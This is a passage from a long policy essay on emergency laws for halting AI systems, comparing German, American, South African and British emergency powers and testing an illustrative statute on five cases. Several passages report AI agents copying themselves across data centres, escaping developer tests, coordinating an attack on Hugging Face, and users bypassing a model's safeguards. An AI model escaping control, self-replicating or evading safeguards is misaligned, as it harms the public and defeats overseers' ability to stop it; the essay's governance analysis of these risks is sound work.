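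An opponent can defeat the case without refuting all five premises. If parliament can act quickly enough itself, the committee is unnecessary. If written limits fail, or the committee approves whatever ministers ask for, the new law only makes a dangerous power easier to use.

### Premise 1: some AI emergencies require orders within hours

If an AI agent is breaking into hospital networks, an order issued days later comes too late to stop it. This one case is enough to make the premise true, but it doesn't show how many AI dangers are as urgent.

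Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Barnett, the lead author of the 2025 paper on halting AI, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- steady improvement in training methods;
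- a new and much more efficient way of building AI;
- the training of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model's weights;
- the release of models that can run and copy themselves without human help.

A model counts as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to build a model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either.

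Hours can matter before a release, because officials can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights but can't undo the publication. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Even if the weights are never published, a trained model is hard to eliminate. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more along the way, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

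Most of the other developments on the list take years. For example, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability, but no single day of that decline would look like an emergency. Estimates of the rate range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, about 1,200 chips could do the same work in four years at the low estimate, and fewer than 30 could do it in two years at the high one.

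Barnett's remedies are therefore slow. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require developers to report their models' abilities, and negotiate with rivals. These are all matters for ordinary statutes and treaties. He also warns that nobody can currently identify the points of no return in advance. A power to act within the hour is of little use if officials can't tell when to use it.

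Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes handling gradual danger with rules modelled on banking, where riskier assets require more capital. Each model used inside a lab would get a score, calculated by multiplying the computing power used in training by two fractions, one for how independently the model can act and one for how much it can affect. If a lab doubled a model's reach by connecting it to more systems, the score would double. The lab would then have to add safeguards, such as tighter network isolation or another independent audit, without anyone having to declare an emergency. The two fractions are rough estimates, and Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot. Still, such rules would deal with many dangers before they became urgent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose requiring a licence before release, which would do the same. They point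 out that governments usually regulate after a disaster. The United States, for instance, created the FAA in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

Neither proposal removes the need for speed entirely. Mehta's includes prepared plans to cut network connections and revoke access immediately. Mark and Scher fear that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. The premise therefore holds only for an attack in progress, an ongoing theft of model weights, or an imminent release. In other cases, an emergency power could do harm by giving legislators an excuse to put off ordinary law, as decree power did in the Reichstag after 1930.

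### Premise 2: without a prepared law, governments will stretch others

Lutnick's use of an export law in June 2026 is the obvious example, and Article 48 supplied many more. There is also some statistical support. About nine in ten constitutions contain an emergency clause, and *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) reports that governments in countries without one are significantly more likely to declare an emergency, other things being equal. Those countries are too few and too unusual to support a firm conclusion, but the finding is evidence against the hope that a government without emergency powers will do without them.

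Voigt also gives a reason to write the law early. After a catastrophe, voters and politicians tend to overreact, and rules adopted in calmer times can protect them from their own panic. This argument applies well to AI, because the months after a deadly AI incident would be a bad time to decide how much power a minister should have over the industry.

Courts may not offer enough protection against stretched powers, because a lawsuit takes longer than a halt. Under the major questions doctrine, US agencies need clear authority from Congress before they decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could regulate frontier AI in this way. But no judge had ruled on the June order by the time it ended, and a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually obey before it sues.

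A harder problem is that a government can keep using its old powers after the new law has passed. Under South Africa's constitution, extending a state of emergency beyond the first few months needs the votes of 60 per cent of the National Assembly. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it month by month without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years.

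A prepared law therefore has to state that officials may halt an AI system in an emergency only under its terms. Judges can enforce such a restriction. When the US Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, several justices relied on Congress's rejection of a seizure power five years earlier. The premise is sound if the law includes this restriction.

### Premise 3: parliament is too slow, so a small body must stand in for it

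When an order must go out within hours, a minister can issue it and parliament can vote on it the following week, as the Bundestag does when the government has sent soldiers abroad in an emergency. The premise that parliament must decide within hours would hold only if legislators alone could issue the order.

The German model does not support that, because the Joint Committee replaces a parliament that cannot meet, not one that is slow. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposes a complete system of emergency powers for use after terrorist attacks. He likewise treats the Joint Committee, in a footnote, as an arrangement for when an attack leaves a legislature without a quorum. In other cases, he would let the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two at most if it is not, and then require a vote of the full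 legislature.

The Joint Committee was also designed to make law, whereas an official who orders a company to switch off a model applies an existing law to one company on one set of facts, much as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX. If the legislature has passed that law in advance, a committee does not need to legislate during the emergency, but someone still needs to check the official.

In the United States, a congressional committee could question officials about a halt order but could not legally cancel it. Congress used to write into many statutes a power to cancel executive decisions by a vote of one or both chambers, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president.

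South Korea shows how quickly a full parliament can act. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the military command banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police blocked the gates and soldiers broke into the building, but members climbed over the fence to get in. Around 1 a.m., the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. The constitution obliges the president to comply if a majority of all members demand this, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

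The vote took about two and a half hours, under far worse conditions than an AI emergency would normally create. If the police had kept out just 40 of those members, the Assembly would have fallen short of the 151 votes it needed. A small committee would have been easier to stop. A government could prevent Germany's 48-member Joint Committee from reaching its minimum of 25 votes by detaining only 24 people.

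Supporters of a small body can fairly answer that the Korean members faced an unusually simple question, because they could see the soldiers. Members asked to extend the shutdown of an AI model would have to judge classified evidence about what it can do, and hundreds of legislators cannot learn to do that in an evening. A parliament with two chambers would also take longer. But these points support having a few legislators study the subject beforehand and advise the rest, as the Joint Committee's right to information about defence plans allows its members to do. They don't show that those few should vote in place of the others, so the premise fails as stated.

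### Premise 4: limits written in advance will hold

Three groups of theorists doubt this premise, for different reasons. Carl Schmitt thought that law cannot provide for emergencies, because nobody can foresee what they will require. AI seems to be an example, since few drafters in 2020 would have thought of agents that coordinate through a shared store of software. But drafters do not have to predict an emergency to settle who decides, how long an order lasts and what nobody may do. The 1968 amendments settle all three, though they do not limit how long the emergency itself may last.

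The legal scholar Oren Gross thinks that emergency powers could be written down but often should not be, because powers written for a crisis tend to spread into normal times. In his model, officials who see no alternative break the law openly, then either ask the public to excuse them or accept punishment. Voigt objects that this approach has no rules for returning to normal. It is also weaker for AI because the order goes to a private company. Customers may sue a company that obeys an order it knows to be unlawful, so its lawyers have good reason to delay when speed matters most.

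Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue in *The Executive Unbound* that statutes do little to restrain a modern president, and that the real restraint comes from elections and public opinion. They say judges and legislators defer to the executive in a crisis because they know only it has the information and speed to respond. *The Bound Executive* (2021) describes this as the conventional account of emergency government and challenges it with evidence from the pandemic.

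#### The National Emergencies Act

The sceptics' best evidence comes from American experience since 1976, when Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to end open-ended emergencies. A president who declares an emergency must name the statutes to be used. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and each chamber must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Under the original act, the two chambers could end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature.

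All of these limits proved weak. Presidents renew emergencies by publishing a short notice, and the one Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis was still in force more than 45 years later. Neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019. After the *Chadha* ruling, Congress had to replace its resolution with one the president can veto.

In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to build a wall for which Congress had refused most of the money. Both chambers voted to end it, with some Republican support, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds. The law did work once, in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution to end the Covid emergency, but he had already planned to end it the following month. *Permanent Emergency* calls the general pattern an "exit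 problem", in which constitutions set out in detail how an emergency begins and much less clearly how it ends.

#### Rising majorities

Ackerman shares much of the sceptics' view of legal texts. "Lawyers are cheap", he writes, and a president can always find some to stretch the wording. His solution is to make the executive return to the legislature again and again for permission, with a larger majority each time. He calls this a supermajoritarian escalator. In a Bundestag of 630 with everyone voting, it would work like this:

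| Period | Approval needed | Yes votes | No votes that end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week (two if parliament is not sitting) | None | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 316 | 315 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 378 | 253 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 441 | 190 |
| Each later two-month period | 80 per cent | 504 | 127 |

This reverses the situation under Article 48 and the National Emergencies Act, in which opponents had to assemble a majority. It also gives a president who will need opposition votes in four months a reason to use the powers carefully from the start.

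South Africa's 60 per cent rule is a simpler version, with a single step up from a simple majority. Ackerman saw that this was a weakness, since the African National Congress had won 266 of 400 seats in 1999 and could have renewed an emergency alone.

Under the escalator, a fifth of the deputies could put a dangerous AI model back online after about seven months by refusing to extend the emergency, and a developer might find it easier to win over a fifth than a half. Ackerman himself criticises Poland's constitution for ending an emergency after a single extension whatever the facts. But parliament can use those months to pass an ordinary law restricting the model, which needs only a simple majority. That would serve the escalator's purpose of moving lasting problems out of emergency law.

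Ackerman also insists that an attack must already have happened, because security services always report threats and leaders could cite them at any time. That requirement would rule out an order to stop an imminent release, one of the few cases in which hours matter. But his reason is good, so anyone who allows halts based on forecasts should demand stronger evidence or a shorter time limit in return. Other objections to his plan matter less here. A halt order detains nobody, so it avoids the criticism in Cole's *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that Ackerman's plan would let the police detain people on little or no evidence.

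#### What the cross-country evidence shows

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tested how emergency clauses work in practice, mainly using an index from 0 to 1. Half of the index measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the other half measures the powers it gains by doing so, such as suspending basic rights, dissolving parliament or censoring the press.

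A constitution's wording is a poor guide to whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, both have the same average score, 0.31. Safeguards have become more common. By 2017, 36 per cent of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from 19 per cent in 1979.

In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) examined whether emergency powers save lives in natural disasters, which governments do not cause. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and allowed for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government. More people died where constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. By their estimates, a country one standard deviation higher on the half of the index that measures these powers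 would have about 16 per cent more deaths in a comparable disaster. The right to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the effect.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their results cast some doubt on this, because they found no significant difference between years with a declared emergency and years without one. If misuse of emergency powers caused the deaths, the link should be stronger in years when governments held those powers. Perhaps generous emergency clauses are partly a sign of the kind of politics that also leads to poor disaster response.

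In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined whether governments obey the constitutional text. They classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, which may only mean that stricter rules are easier to break. But that does not explain why, among emergencies prompted by domestic events, unlawful ones were more likely in countries whose constitutions permit emergencies on more grounds, since staying within the law should have been easier there.

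For the pandemic, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, again link more permissive clauses to more unlawful behaviour, but this time, surprisingly, democracies were substantially more likely than autocracies to break the rules. A good democratic record therefore doesn't guarantee that a government will follow the law in an emergency. Even lawful emergencies can do harm. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency, although the crises behind the emergencies may explain part of this.

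On the other side, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found signs that constitutions constrain even governments that came to power in military coups, and roughly six in seven declarations were lawful. An article on Verfassungsblog finds no strong indication either way. It contrasts Mexico, which has declared one emergency under its 1917 constitution, in 1942, with countries that have lived under almost permanent emergencies despite their safeguards.

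None of these studies concerns orders to a single company, so they apply to AI only by analogy. They suggest that drafters should grant few powers on few grounds. The American experience also suggests that a limit is weak if the person it restrains can renew the power, or if opponents need a majority to enforce it. A limit that takes effect automatically, such as an expiry date in the statute, is more promising, and it would survive *Chadha* because it needs no further act of Congress. The premise therefore holds for some limits, but not for many of those that legislatures write.

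### Premise 5: a cross-party committee restrains abuse

A committee with seats in proportion to party strength has the same majority as the parliament that chose it. If it decides by simple majority, the governing parties can approve whatever their ministers want. In a parliamentary system they usually will, since a public defeat could bring down their own government. The two-thirds rule of 1968 gives the opposition a say, but it also lets a third of the members block an urgently needed halt.

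This dilemma exists only because the committee makes the decision. Ackerman wants oversight committees on which the opposition holds most of the seats and provides the chair. The majority picks the chair from three opposition candidates, and the executive must give the committee all documents immediately. When one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress, the party without the presidency controls the committee. No government would let its opponents decide whether to stop an attack, but it can let them investigate how it used the power. An oversight committee can therefore be much more independent than a substitute parliament.

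Opposition control has limits. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby hard against restraint and perhaps to use their models to influence public opinion. Giving each main party a seat does not help much if both depend on the same donors.

Secrecy can leave even a determined critic unable to act. In July 2003 the Bush administration briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on its programme of surveillance without warrants, but barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme. It continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper more than two years later. Meanwhile, the administration could say that it had informed Congress. Under Ackerman's plan the committee, not the executive, decides how much to tell other legislators and the public, so Rockefeller could have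 taken his doubts to the committee.

The members also need facts that the government may lack. Barnett warns that a developer could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Mehta notes that the two US bodies best placed to collect AI incident reports, the export-control bureau and the government's AI testing centre, cannot require developers to submit them. Outside testing helps only if the testers have enough access to the model. In Mehta's provisional scheme for weighing tests, an hour with full access to a model's weights counts as one hour, while an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2 hours.

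Without its own sources, a committee would have to choose between the developer's account and the ministry's, as everyone did in June 2026. Barnett suggests mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, outside audits, and inspectors stationed permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at power plants. A committee could use all of these measures, but none of them requires one.

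The most worrying abuse is that a government could halt private AI systems while continuing to run its own, which the 1968 procedure would not bring before the committee. Barnett expects some states to stockpile chips before a ban, to keep military data centres out of any tracking scheme, and possibly to run secret research programmes. Each halt order would then increase the government's advantage over everyone else, including its political opponents, even if it had genuine safety reasons for the order.

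Only the government can apply for a state of defence, and an AI committee that relied on government applications in the same way would see only the private systems ministers want to stop. H.R. 9917 also leaves out the government's own systems, because it covers companies that sell access to their systems and not a model a government department runs for itself. The governing parties would also be reluctant to expose a military programme, and opposition members could not ask about one they had never heard of.

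There is a case for some exemptions. If a hostile agent is attacking the power grid, the defence ministry may need a similar model to fight it. But the government should have to ask for the exemption and explain it to people outside the executive. Otherwise a safety measure could concentrate the most capable AI in the hands of ministers. A cross-party committee restrains abuse only if it has opposition leadership, independent information and access to the government's systems. The 1968 committee was not designed with these needs in mind for AI, and party balance alone does not meet them.

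### The conclusion that survives

The case for preparing a law is sound, because a few AI emergencies leave only hours to act and governments without a suitable law have improvised with unsuitable ones. But the law does not need a substitute parliament, since a minister can issue an emergency order and the full parliament can vote on it within days.

The remaining argument supports a narrow statute that would let a named official halt an AI system for a short, fixed period, on listed grounds. The statute would bar the use of other laws for the same purpose. The halt would end automatically unless the full legislature extended it. A small committee led by the opposition would see the evidence, advise the legislature before it voted, and check whether the government was still running systems like the one it had stopped.

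Someone who agrees with Posner and Vermeule can still reject this weaker conclusion, because they will expect legislators to extend every halt that a president calls vital to national security. The record of the National Emergencies Act makes that fear reasonable. But an automatic expiry date would at least force legislators to vote for the extension in public, whereas for more than 40 years under the act Congress could let emergencies continue by doing nothing.

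## A German-style scheme for AI, clause by clause and tested on cases

The scheme below translates the 1968 design into a short AI statute for a country with a parliamentary government. It is an illustration for testing, not a recommendation. It sets explicit deadlines because an expiry date is useful only if it is well chosen. A halt that lapses after six hours may end before engineers have found the fault, while a two-month halt can ruin a company before any legislator has voted. The scheme lets the committee vote on halt orders, although an advisory committee would be enough in most AI emergencies, because without that vote too little of the German design would be left to test.

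### The ten clauses

| Clause | Illustrative rule | The rule of 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system is killing people or disabling an essential service, or will do so within days; or someone is stealing or about to publish the weights of a model that has failed a published danger test | An armed attack, or the imminent threat of one |
| Who orders | One named minister, with the written agreement of the head of the national AI testing body | The government applies and legislators declare |
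| Committee approval | 21 members, with seats by party strength; 11 yes votes, at least three of them from the opposition | 48 members; two thirds of the votes cast and at least 25 |
| Powers | Five listed measures against named systems | Almost all of parliament's powers to make law |
| Forbidden acts | No state use of a halted model, no ban on publishing research, no halt under any other law | No change to the Basic Law |
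| Sunset | 48 hours on the minister's order, 14 more days with the committee's approval, then 60 days for each vote of the full parliament, twice at most | The committee's laws lapse six months after the emergency, which has no end date |
| Repeal | The full parliament, by simple majority, at any time | The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent |
| Court review | The company or an affected customer can sue; a court rules within seven days on whether the trigger was met | The Constitutional Court keeps its powers |
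| Restart | The order states its conditions, and the company restarts in stages as it meets them | Older laws apply again automatically |
| Peacetime | Briefings every three months, two drills a year | The government informs the committee of its defence plans |

The five measures are stopping a model from answering, suspending named accounts or tools, disconnecting named servers, pausing a named training run, and postponing the publication of weights. The minister must choose the narrowest one that would end the danger. With every extension, a halt can last 136 days.

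The trigger keeps the best feature of the 1968 text by naming facts instead of a general danger to public order. This is harder for AI than for an armed attack. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that several provisions of a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. If a definition is left for later, it may never be written. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

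*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. Companies have an interest in defining incidents narrowly, so in the illustrative scheme the testing body writes the list of incidents after consulting them.

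If no harm has occurred yet, the minister must point to a specific act under way, such as preparations for an intrusion. Evidence that a model could help an attacker is not enough, because nearly every frontier model could. A failed danger test is enough if the model's weights have been stolen or published, because nobody can get them back. Khan warns that there is no agreed way to test a model, even for hacking and biological weapons, so the testing body would have to choose a method in advance and defend it in court.

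The 1968 drafters had legislators make the declaration. In this scheme the minister acts first, as a German government can when it sends soldiers abroad in an emergency, because software can do most of its damage before a committee meets. The second signature is a modest check, since the head of the testing body also works for the government, but it puts the technical judgment in writing under the name of someone the committee can question.

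The committee keeps the proportional seats, the substitutes, the ban on ministers and the appointment of members in peacetime, but its voting rule is different. A coalition with 52 per cent of parliament would hold 11 of the 21 seats. Under the German rule, its members could approve an order alone whenever five of the ten opposition members were missing, because 11 is more than two thirds of 16. Requiring three opposition votes prevents this, but it works badly when the coalition is very large. If the opposition had only four seats, two of its members could block every halt. A real statute should therefore probably require a share of the opposition's votes instead of a fixed number.

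Unlike the Joint Committee, this committee can't pass laws. It can approve, narrow or refuse a listed measure. The scheme forbids restrictions on research, partly because of American law. Mark and Scher expect US courts to accept a properly drafted restriction on releasing models. To ban the publication of research, the government would have to meet a much stricter test by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

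If parliament is dissolved during a halt, the committee's members stay in office until the new parliament meets, and they can extend the halt by 14 days at a time. This rule is needed because a dissolved parliament can't vote on extensions, and Weimar presidents used dissolution to escape the Reichstag's control. Forbidding elections during a halt would also solve the problem, but it would be excessive in a dispute with one company.

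The restart clause is new. In June 2026 Anthropic's models returned in stages, after the company had trained a classifier against the known bypass. Perez thinks existing stop provisions contain almost nothing on this kind of structured reopening. In the illustrative scheme, conditions for restarting may address only the danger stated in the order. If the company shows that it has met them, it may restart after three days unless the minister refuses and gives reasons, which the court can review.

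The drills need the most defending, because they cost money every year and the emergency they prepare for may never come. Perez describes an accident at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The button worked, and anyone was allowed to press it. An official who has a new legal power but has never practiced using it may hesitate in the same way.

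Operators may hesitate too if a halt would leave them with no service. A written submission to the UK Parliament criticises a British bill for requiring neither a working means of shutdown nor a fallback, which gives operators a reason to keep a compromised system running. The drills should therefore include switching a hospital or a power company to its fallback.

### What different clocks would have done in June

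The real directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. If the committee had approved the order, three versions of the clocks would have run as follows.

| Version | Minister acts alone until | Full parliament must vote by |
|---|---|---|
| Tight: 12 hours, then 3 days | Saturday 13 June, 5:21 a.m. | Tuesday 16 June |
| Illustrative: 48 hours, then 14 days | Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. | Sunday 28 June |
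| Loose: 7 days, then 30 days | Friday 19 June, 5:21 p.m. | Sunday 19 July |

The tight version is a weaker control than it looks, because it would have forced the committee to vote before dawn on Saturday, and Anthropic's engineers did not meet government officials until Monday. Members would have had little to go on except the minister's word, and legislators in that position tend to approve what they are told is urgent. The full parliament would have voted one day after the first technical meeting.

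Under the loose version, the full parliament would never have voted, because the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, nearly three weeks before the deadline. Customers would also have lost access to the model for a week without any legislator's consent.

The middle version also has a flaw, because the committee's deadline would also have passed before Monday's meeting. A first deadline of four days would have fixed this, but it would have allowed two more days of unchecked power. It may be better to keep the 48-hour deadline and let the committee extend an order once, for three days, if its members don't yet know enough to decide. Nobody can choose the ideal length in advance, but the exact length matters less than what happens by default when a deadline passes. In this scheme the halt ends, so delay works against the minister.

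That default also gives a developer a reason to stall, since a company that answers questions slowly for two days may get its model back. The statute would need to require the company to hand over evidence, and to pause the time limit while the company withholds it. Perez proposes a similar right for authorities and independent evaluators to see the evidence on which a stop must rest.

### Five cases

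#### The June 2026 directive

The June order would probably have failed at the first clause. Researchers had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but the government has published no evidence that anyone was about to do serious damage that way. If officials knew that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, as one report suggested, they could have shown the committee the evidence in secret, but they would then have had to explain why suspending that group's accounts was not enough.

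The restart clause would have changed the negotiations. Officials could have demanded a new classifier, because it addresses a concern about a bypass, but they could not have made the restart conditional on the computing power that Anthropic also promised.

All of this depends on the ban on using other laws. Without it, the commerce secretary could ignore the scheme and send another export-control letter. The committee would also need its own technical staff, because the main dispute in June was whether other models could do the same thing, and neither side was neutral.

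#### Loss of control at several firms overnight

Suppose that at 2 a.m., agents running on three companies' models begin copying themselves between data centres and locking hospital records. Part of this has happened. Perez reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the July 2026 incident, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents escaped its tests and reached other organisations, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

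The scheme lets the minister act that night, without waiting for the committee, which votes later. The hard part is identifying the developer to whom the order should apply. In the July attack, identifying the developer took days, so a 48-hour order would have expired first.

The minister should therefore begin with the data centres the agents are using, and issue a separate order to each developer once investigators have identified it. Because each new order has its own time limit, a minister could abuse the power by reissuing an order to extend a halt indefinitely. The statute would have to forbid a second order against the same system on the same facts unless the committee agrees.

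The scheme still fails if the agents copy themselves faster than officials can find the servers. Perez argues that lawmakers should treat some failures as normal and plan for them, with fallbacks that do not depend on AI. A hospital, for example, could keep paper records and staff who know how to use them.

#### A six-month halt to training

The scheme's 136-day limit rules out a six-month (about 183-day) national halt to training large models. The limit is deliberate, because a halt that binds every company in the country is a general law, and a government that could impose one through repeated emergency orders would be legislating by decree.

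The practical requirements also take far longer to put in place than an emergency allows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a "pause button" for training would need: limits on computing power, a way to trace chips and their users, and legal controls on sales and production. It cites proposals for a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a computing cluster. At full speed, a cluster that size would reach the training threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed it would take just under three days, so a company willing to cheat could do it between monthly inspections.

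Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise any threshold, because training methods keep improving. Revising thresholds would give an emergency committee a lot of discretion, so the task is better suited to a regulator under an ordinary statute.

Another part of the German design fits this case much better than the committee does. Parliament could pass the training law in calm times and leave it dormant until two thirds of the full chamber voted to unlock it. The emergency scheme would then need only to let the minister, with the committee's support, pause a run that looked dangerous for up to 16 days while parliament debated whether to unlock the law.

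#### A government that wants the model for itself

Suppose a defence ministry wants a developer's best model for cyber operations, and the company refuses. The ministry finds a plausible safety incident, orders the company to halt the model, and offers to lift the order in return for a copy of the weights.

The scheme forbids this by banning state use of a halted model and by limiting the restart conditions. The company keeps the weights throughout. A ministry with a genuine need would have to use a separate requisition law with its own safeguards. Article 14 of the Basic Law, for example, permits expropriation only for the public good and under a law that settles the nature and extent of compensation.

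The 1968 emergency rules are surprisingly weak on this point. In a state of defence, Article 115c allows a law to regulate compensation provisionally, and the Joint Committee could pass such a law if the Bundestag could not meet. A design that protects parliament from the executive would not by itself protect a developer from the two of them. Copying the German text here would therefore be a mistake, and the ban has to be written into the AI statute separately.

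If officials copy the weights despite the ban, a judge can order them to delete the copy, but nobody can easily prove that they have deleted it. A developer that depends on government contracts might also hand over the model voluntarily, and then the committee would have no order to examine. A takeover would still be possible under the scheme, but it would be unlawful, and opponents would have a forum in which to expose it.

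#### An attack that stops parliament from meeting

In the last case, an AI-assisted attack cuts off electricity and telephone networks across the country. Trains have stopped, and most members of parliament can't reach the capital or vote remotely. The minister has ordered two data centres to disconnect their servers.

The time limits become dangerous here, because the order would lapse after 48 hours with nobody able to meet and extend it, and a customer could then demand that its servers go back online in the middle of the attack. The committee is the obvious body to extend the order, since 21 people in known places are easier to assemble than several hundred. Its members would need satellite phones, a meeting place with its own power and a few rehearsals. If even the committee can't meet, the order should continue until 48 hours after either body can meet, but the minister should gain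 no new powers in the meantime.

Of the five cases, only this one needs a true substitute for parliament, and extending a halt order would be a small part of that body's work. A country without power or communications may need new laws on food, money, policing and hospitals, which a committee confined to AI could not pass. The substitute would have to be a general emergency parliament, covering any disaster that prevents legislators from meeting. Germany's Joint Committee is limited to armed attack, so Germany would have no such body during a purely criminal attack by rogue software.

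A government could also exaggerate the disruption to avoid facing the full parliament. The scheme could reasonably borrow Sweden's solution, which lets other legislators decide whether the substitute body takes over.

### An American version without the committee's vote

The third clause would be unconstitutional in the United States under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The case concerned Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others. It passed the resolution without a debate or a recorded vote, and members had not received a printed text.

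The Court held that the House had in effect legislated without the Senate or the president. Powell (1983), in *INS v. Chadha*, agreed with the result but worried that the ruling was too broad, because Congress had written similar vetoes into hundreds of statutes since the 1930s. He would have decided the case on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court by judging individuals. An AI committee would also fail on that ground, because it would judge whether one company's system met a legal test.

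The US Supreme Court ruled out the most obvious way around this in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 law on the budget deficit had given the comptroller general, the head of the government's audit office, the final say over automatic spending cuts. Congress could remove this official by joint resolution. The Court held that an officer under Congress's control may not carry out the laws, because Congress may not carry them out itself. Congress therefore could not approve halt orders through an AI commissioner it could dismiss.

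Congress can still limit how long an authority lasts and require formal reports. The Court wrote in a footnote to *Chadha* that both lie well within Congress's power. Another footnote quotes James Madison, who expected in 1787 that legislators would handle doubtful cases by "limiting the duration of laws as to require renewal instead of repeal".

The 1985 budget law contained a usable backup procedure in case the courts struck down the main one. A temporary joint committee had five days to send both chambers a resolution. The chambers had to vote on it without amendments, and it took effect if the president signed it.

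An American version combining these elements could let the president's official order a 16-day halt but require the official to give a joint committee the evidence within 48 hours. The committee would report within five days of receiving the evidence, and the halt would end on the sixteenth day unless both chambers passed an extension and the president signed it. The committee could ask questions and make recommendations, but its votes would have no legal effect. Each chamber would also need special rules for a quick vote, because otherwise 41 of the 100 senators could end a halt by prolonging the debate.

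*Chadha* weakens repeal much more than a sunset. Congress would need two thirds of each chamber to override a veto and end a halt early against the president's wishes, but either chamber could let the halt lapse by refusing to extend it. The first time limit should therefore be shorter in the United States than in a country where parliament can cancel an order by simple majority, and sixteen days may be too long.

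An extension that names a single company raises a further problem, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish anyone by statute. But a temporary safety measure is probably not punishment. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software from government computers, finding that the law was meant to protect those computers.

### Germany and the European Union

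The German Constitutional Court's 2012 ruling on the euro panel means a statute can't exclude most deputies from a decision merely because it is urgent. A 21-member committee that approved halts for two weeks would do that. Germany would therefore need either a constitutional amendment or a scheme in which the full Bundestag votes within about a week and the committee only prepares the decision. The second option is simpler and loses little, because the Bundestag can usually meet within a week.

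EU law limits what any German body could order. The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, so a German minister could not halt a model merely for breaking them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act does not change this. A German order against a system attacking the power grid would therefore have a fairly strong legal basis. Germany would lack that basis for an order prompted by damage to consumers and would have to ask the Commission to act.

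A government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. The EU's Court of Justice has rejected that argument in cases about the storage of telephone data. EU rules also protect online services based in another member state, but they allow exceptions for public security, and in urgent cases a government can act first and notify the Commission afterwards. The 48-hour clock could run alongside such a notification.

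### Britain and the Civil Contingencies Act

In Britain an ordinary statute could enact every clause, including the committee's vote, because no constitutional court can strike down an act of Parliament. But a government with a majority could repeal the safeguards just as easily.

Britain also already has a general emergency law with explicit time limits, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make emergency regulations if an emergency has occurred or is about to occur and if new provisions are necessary and urgent. The time limits compare as follows.

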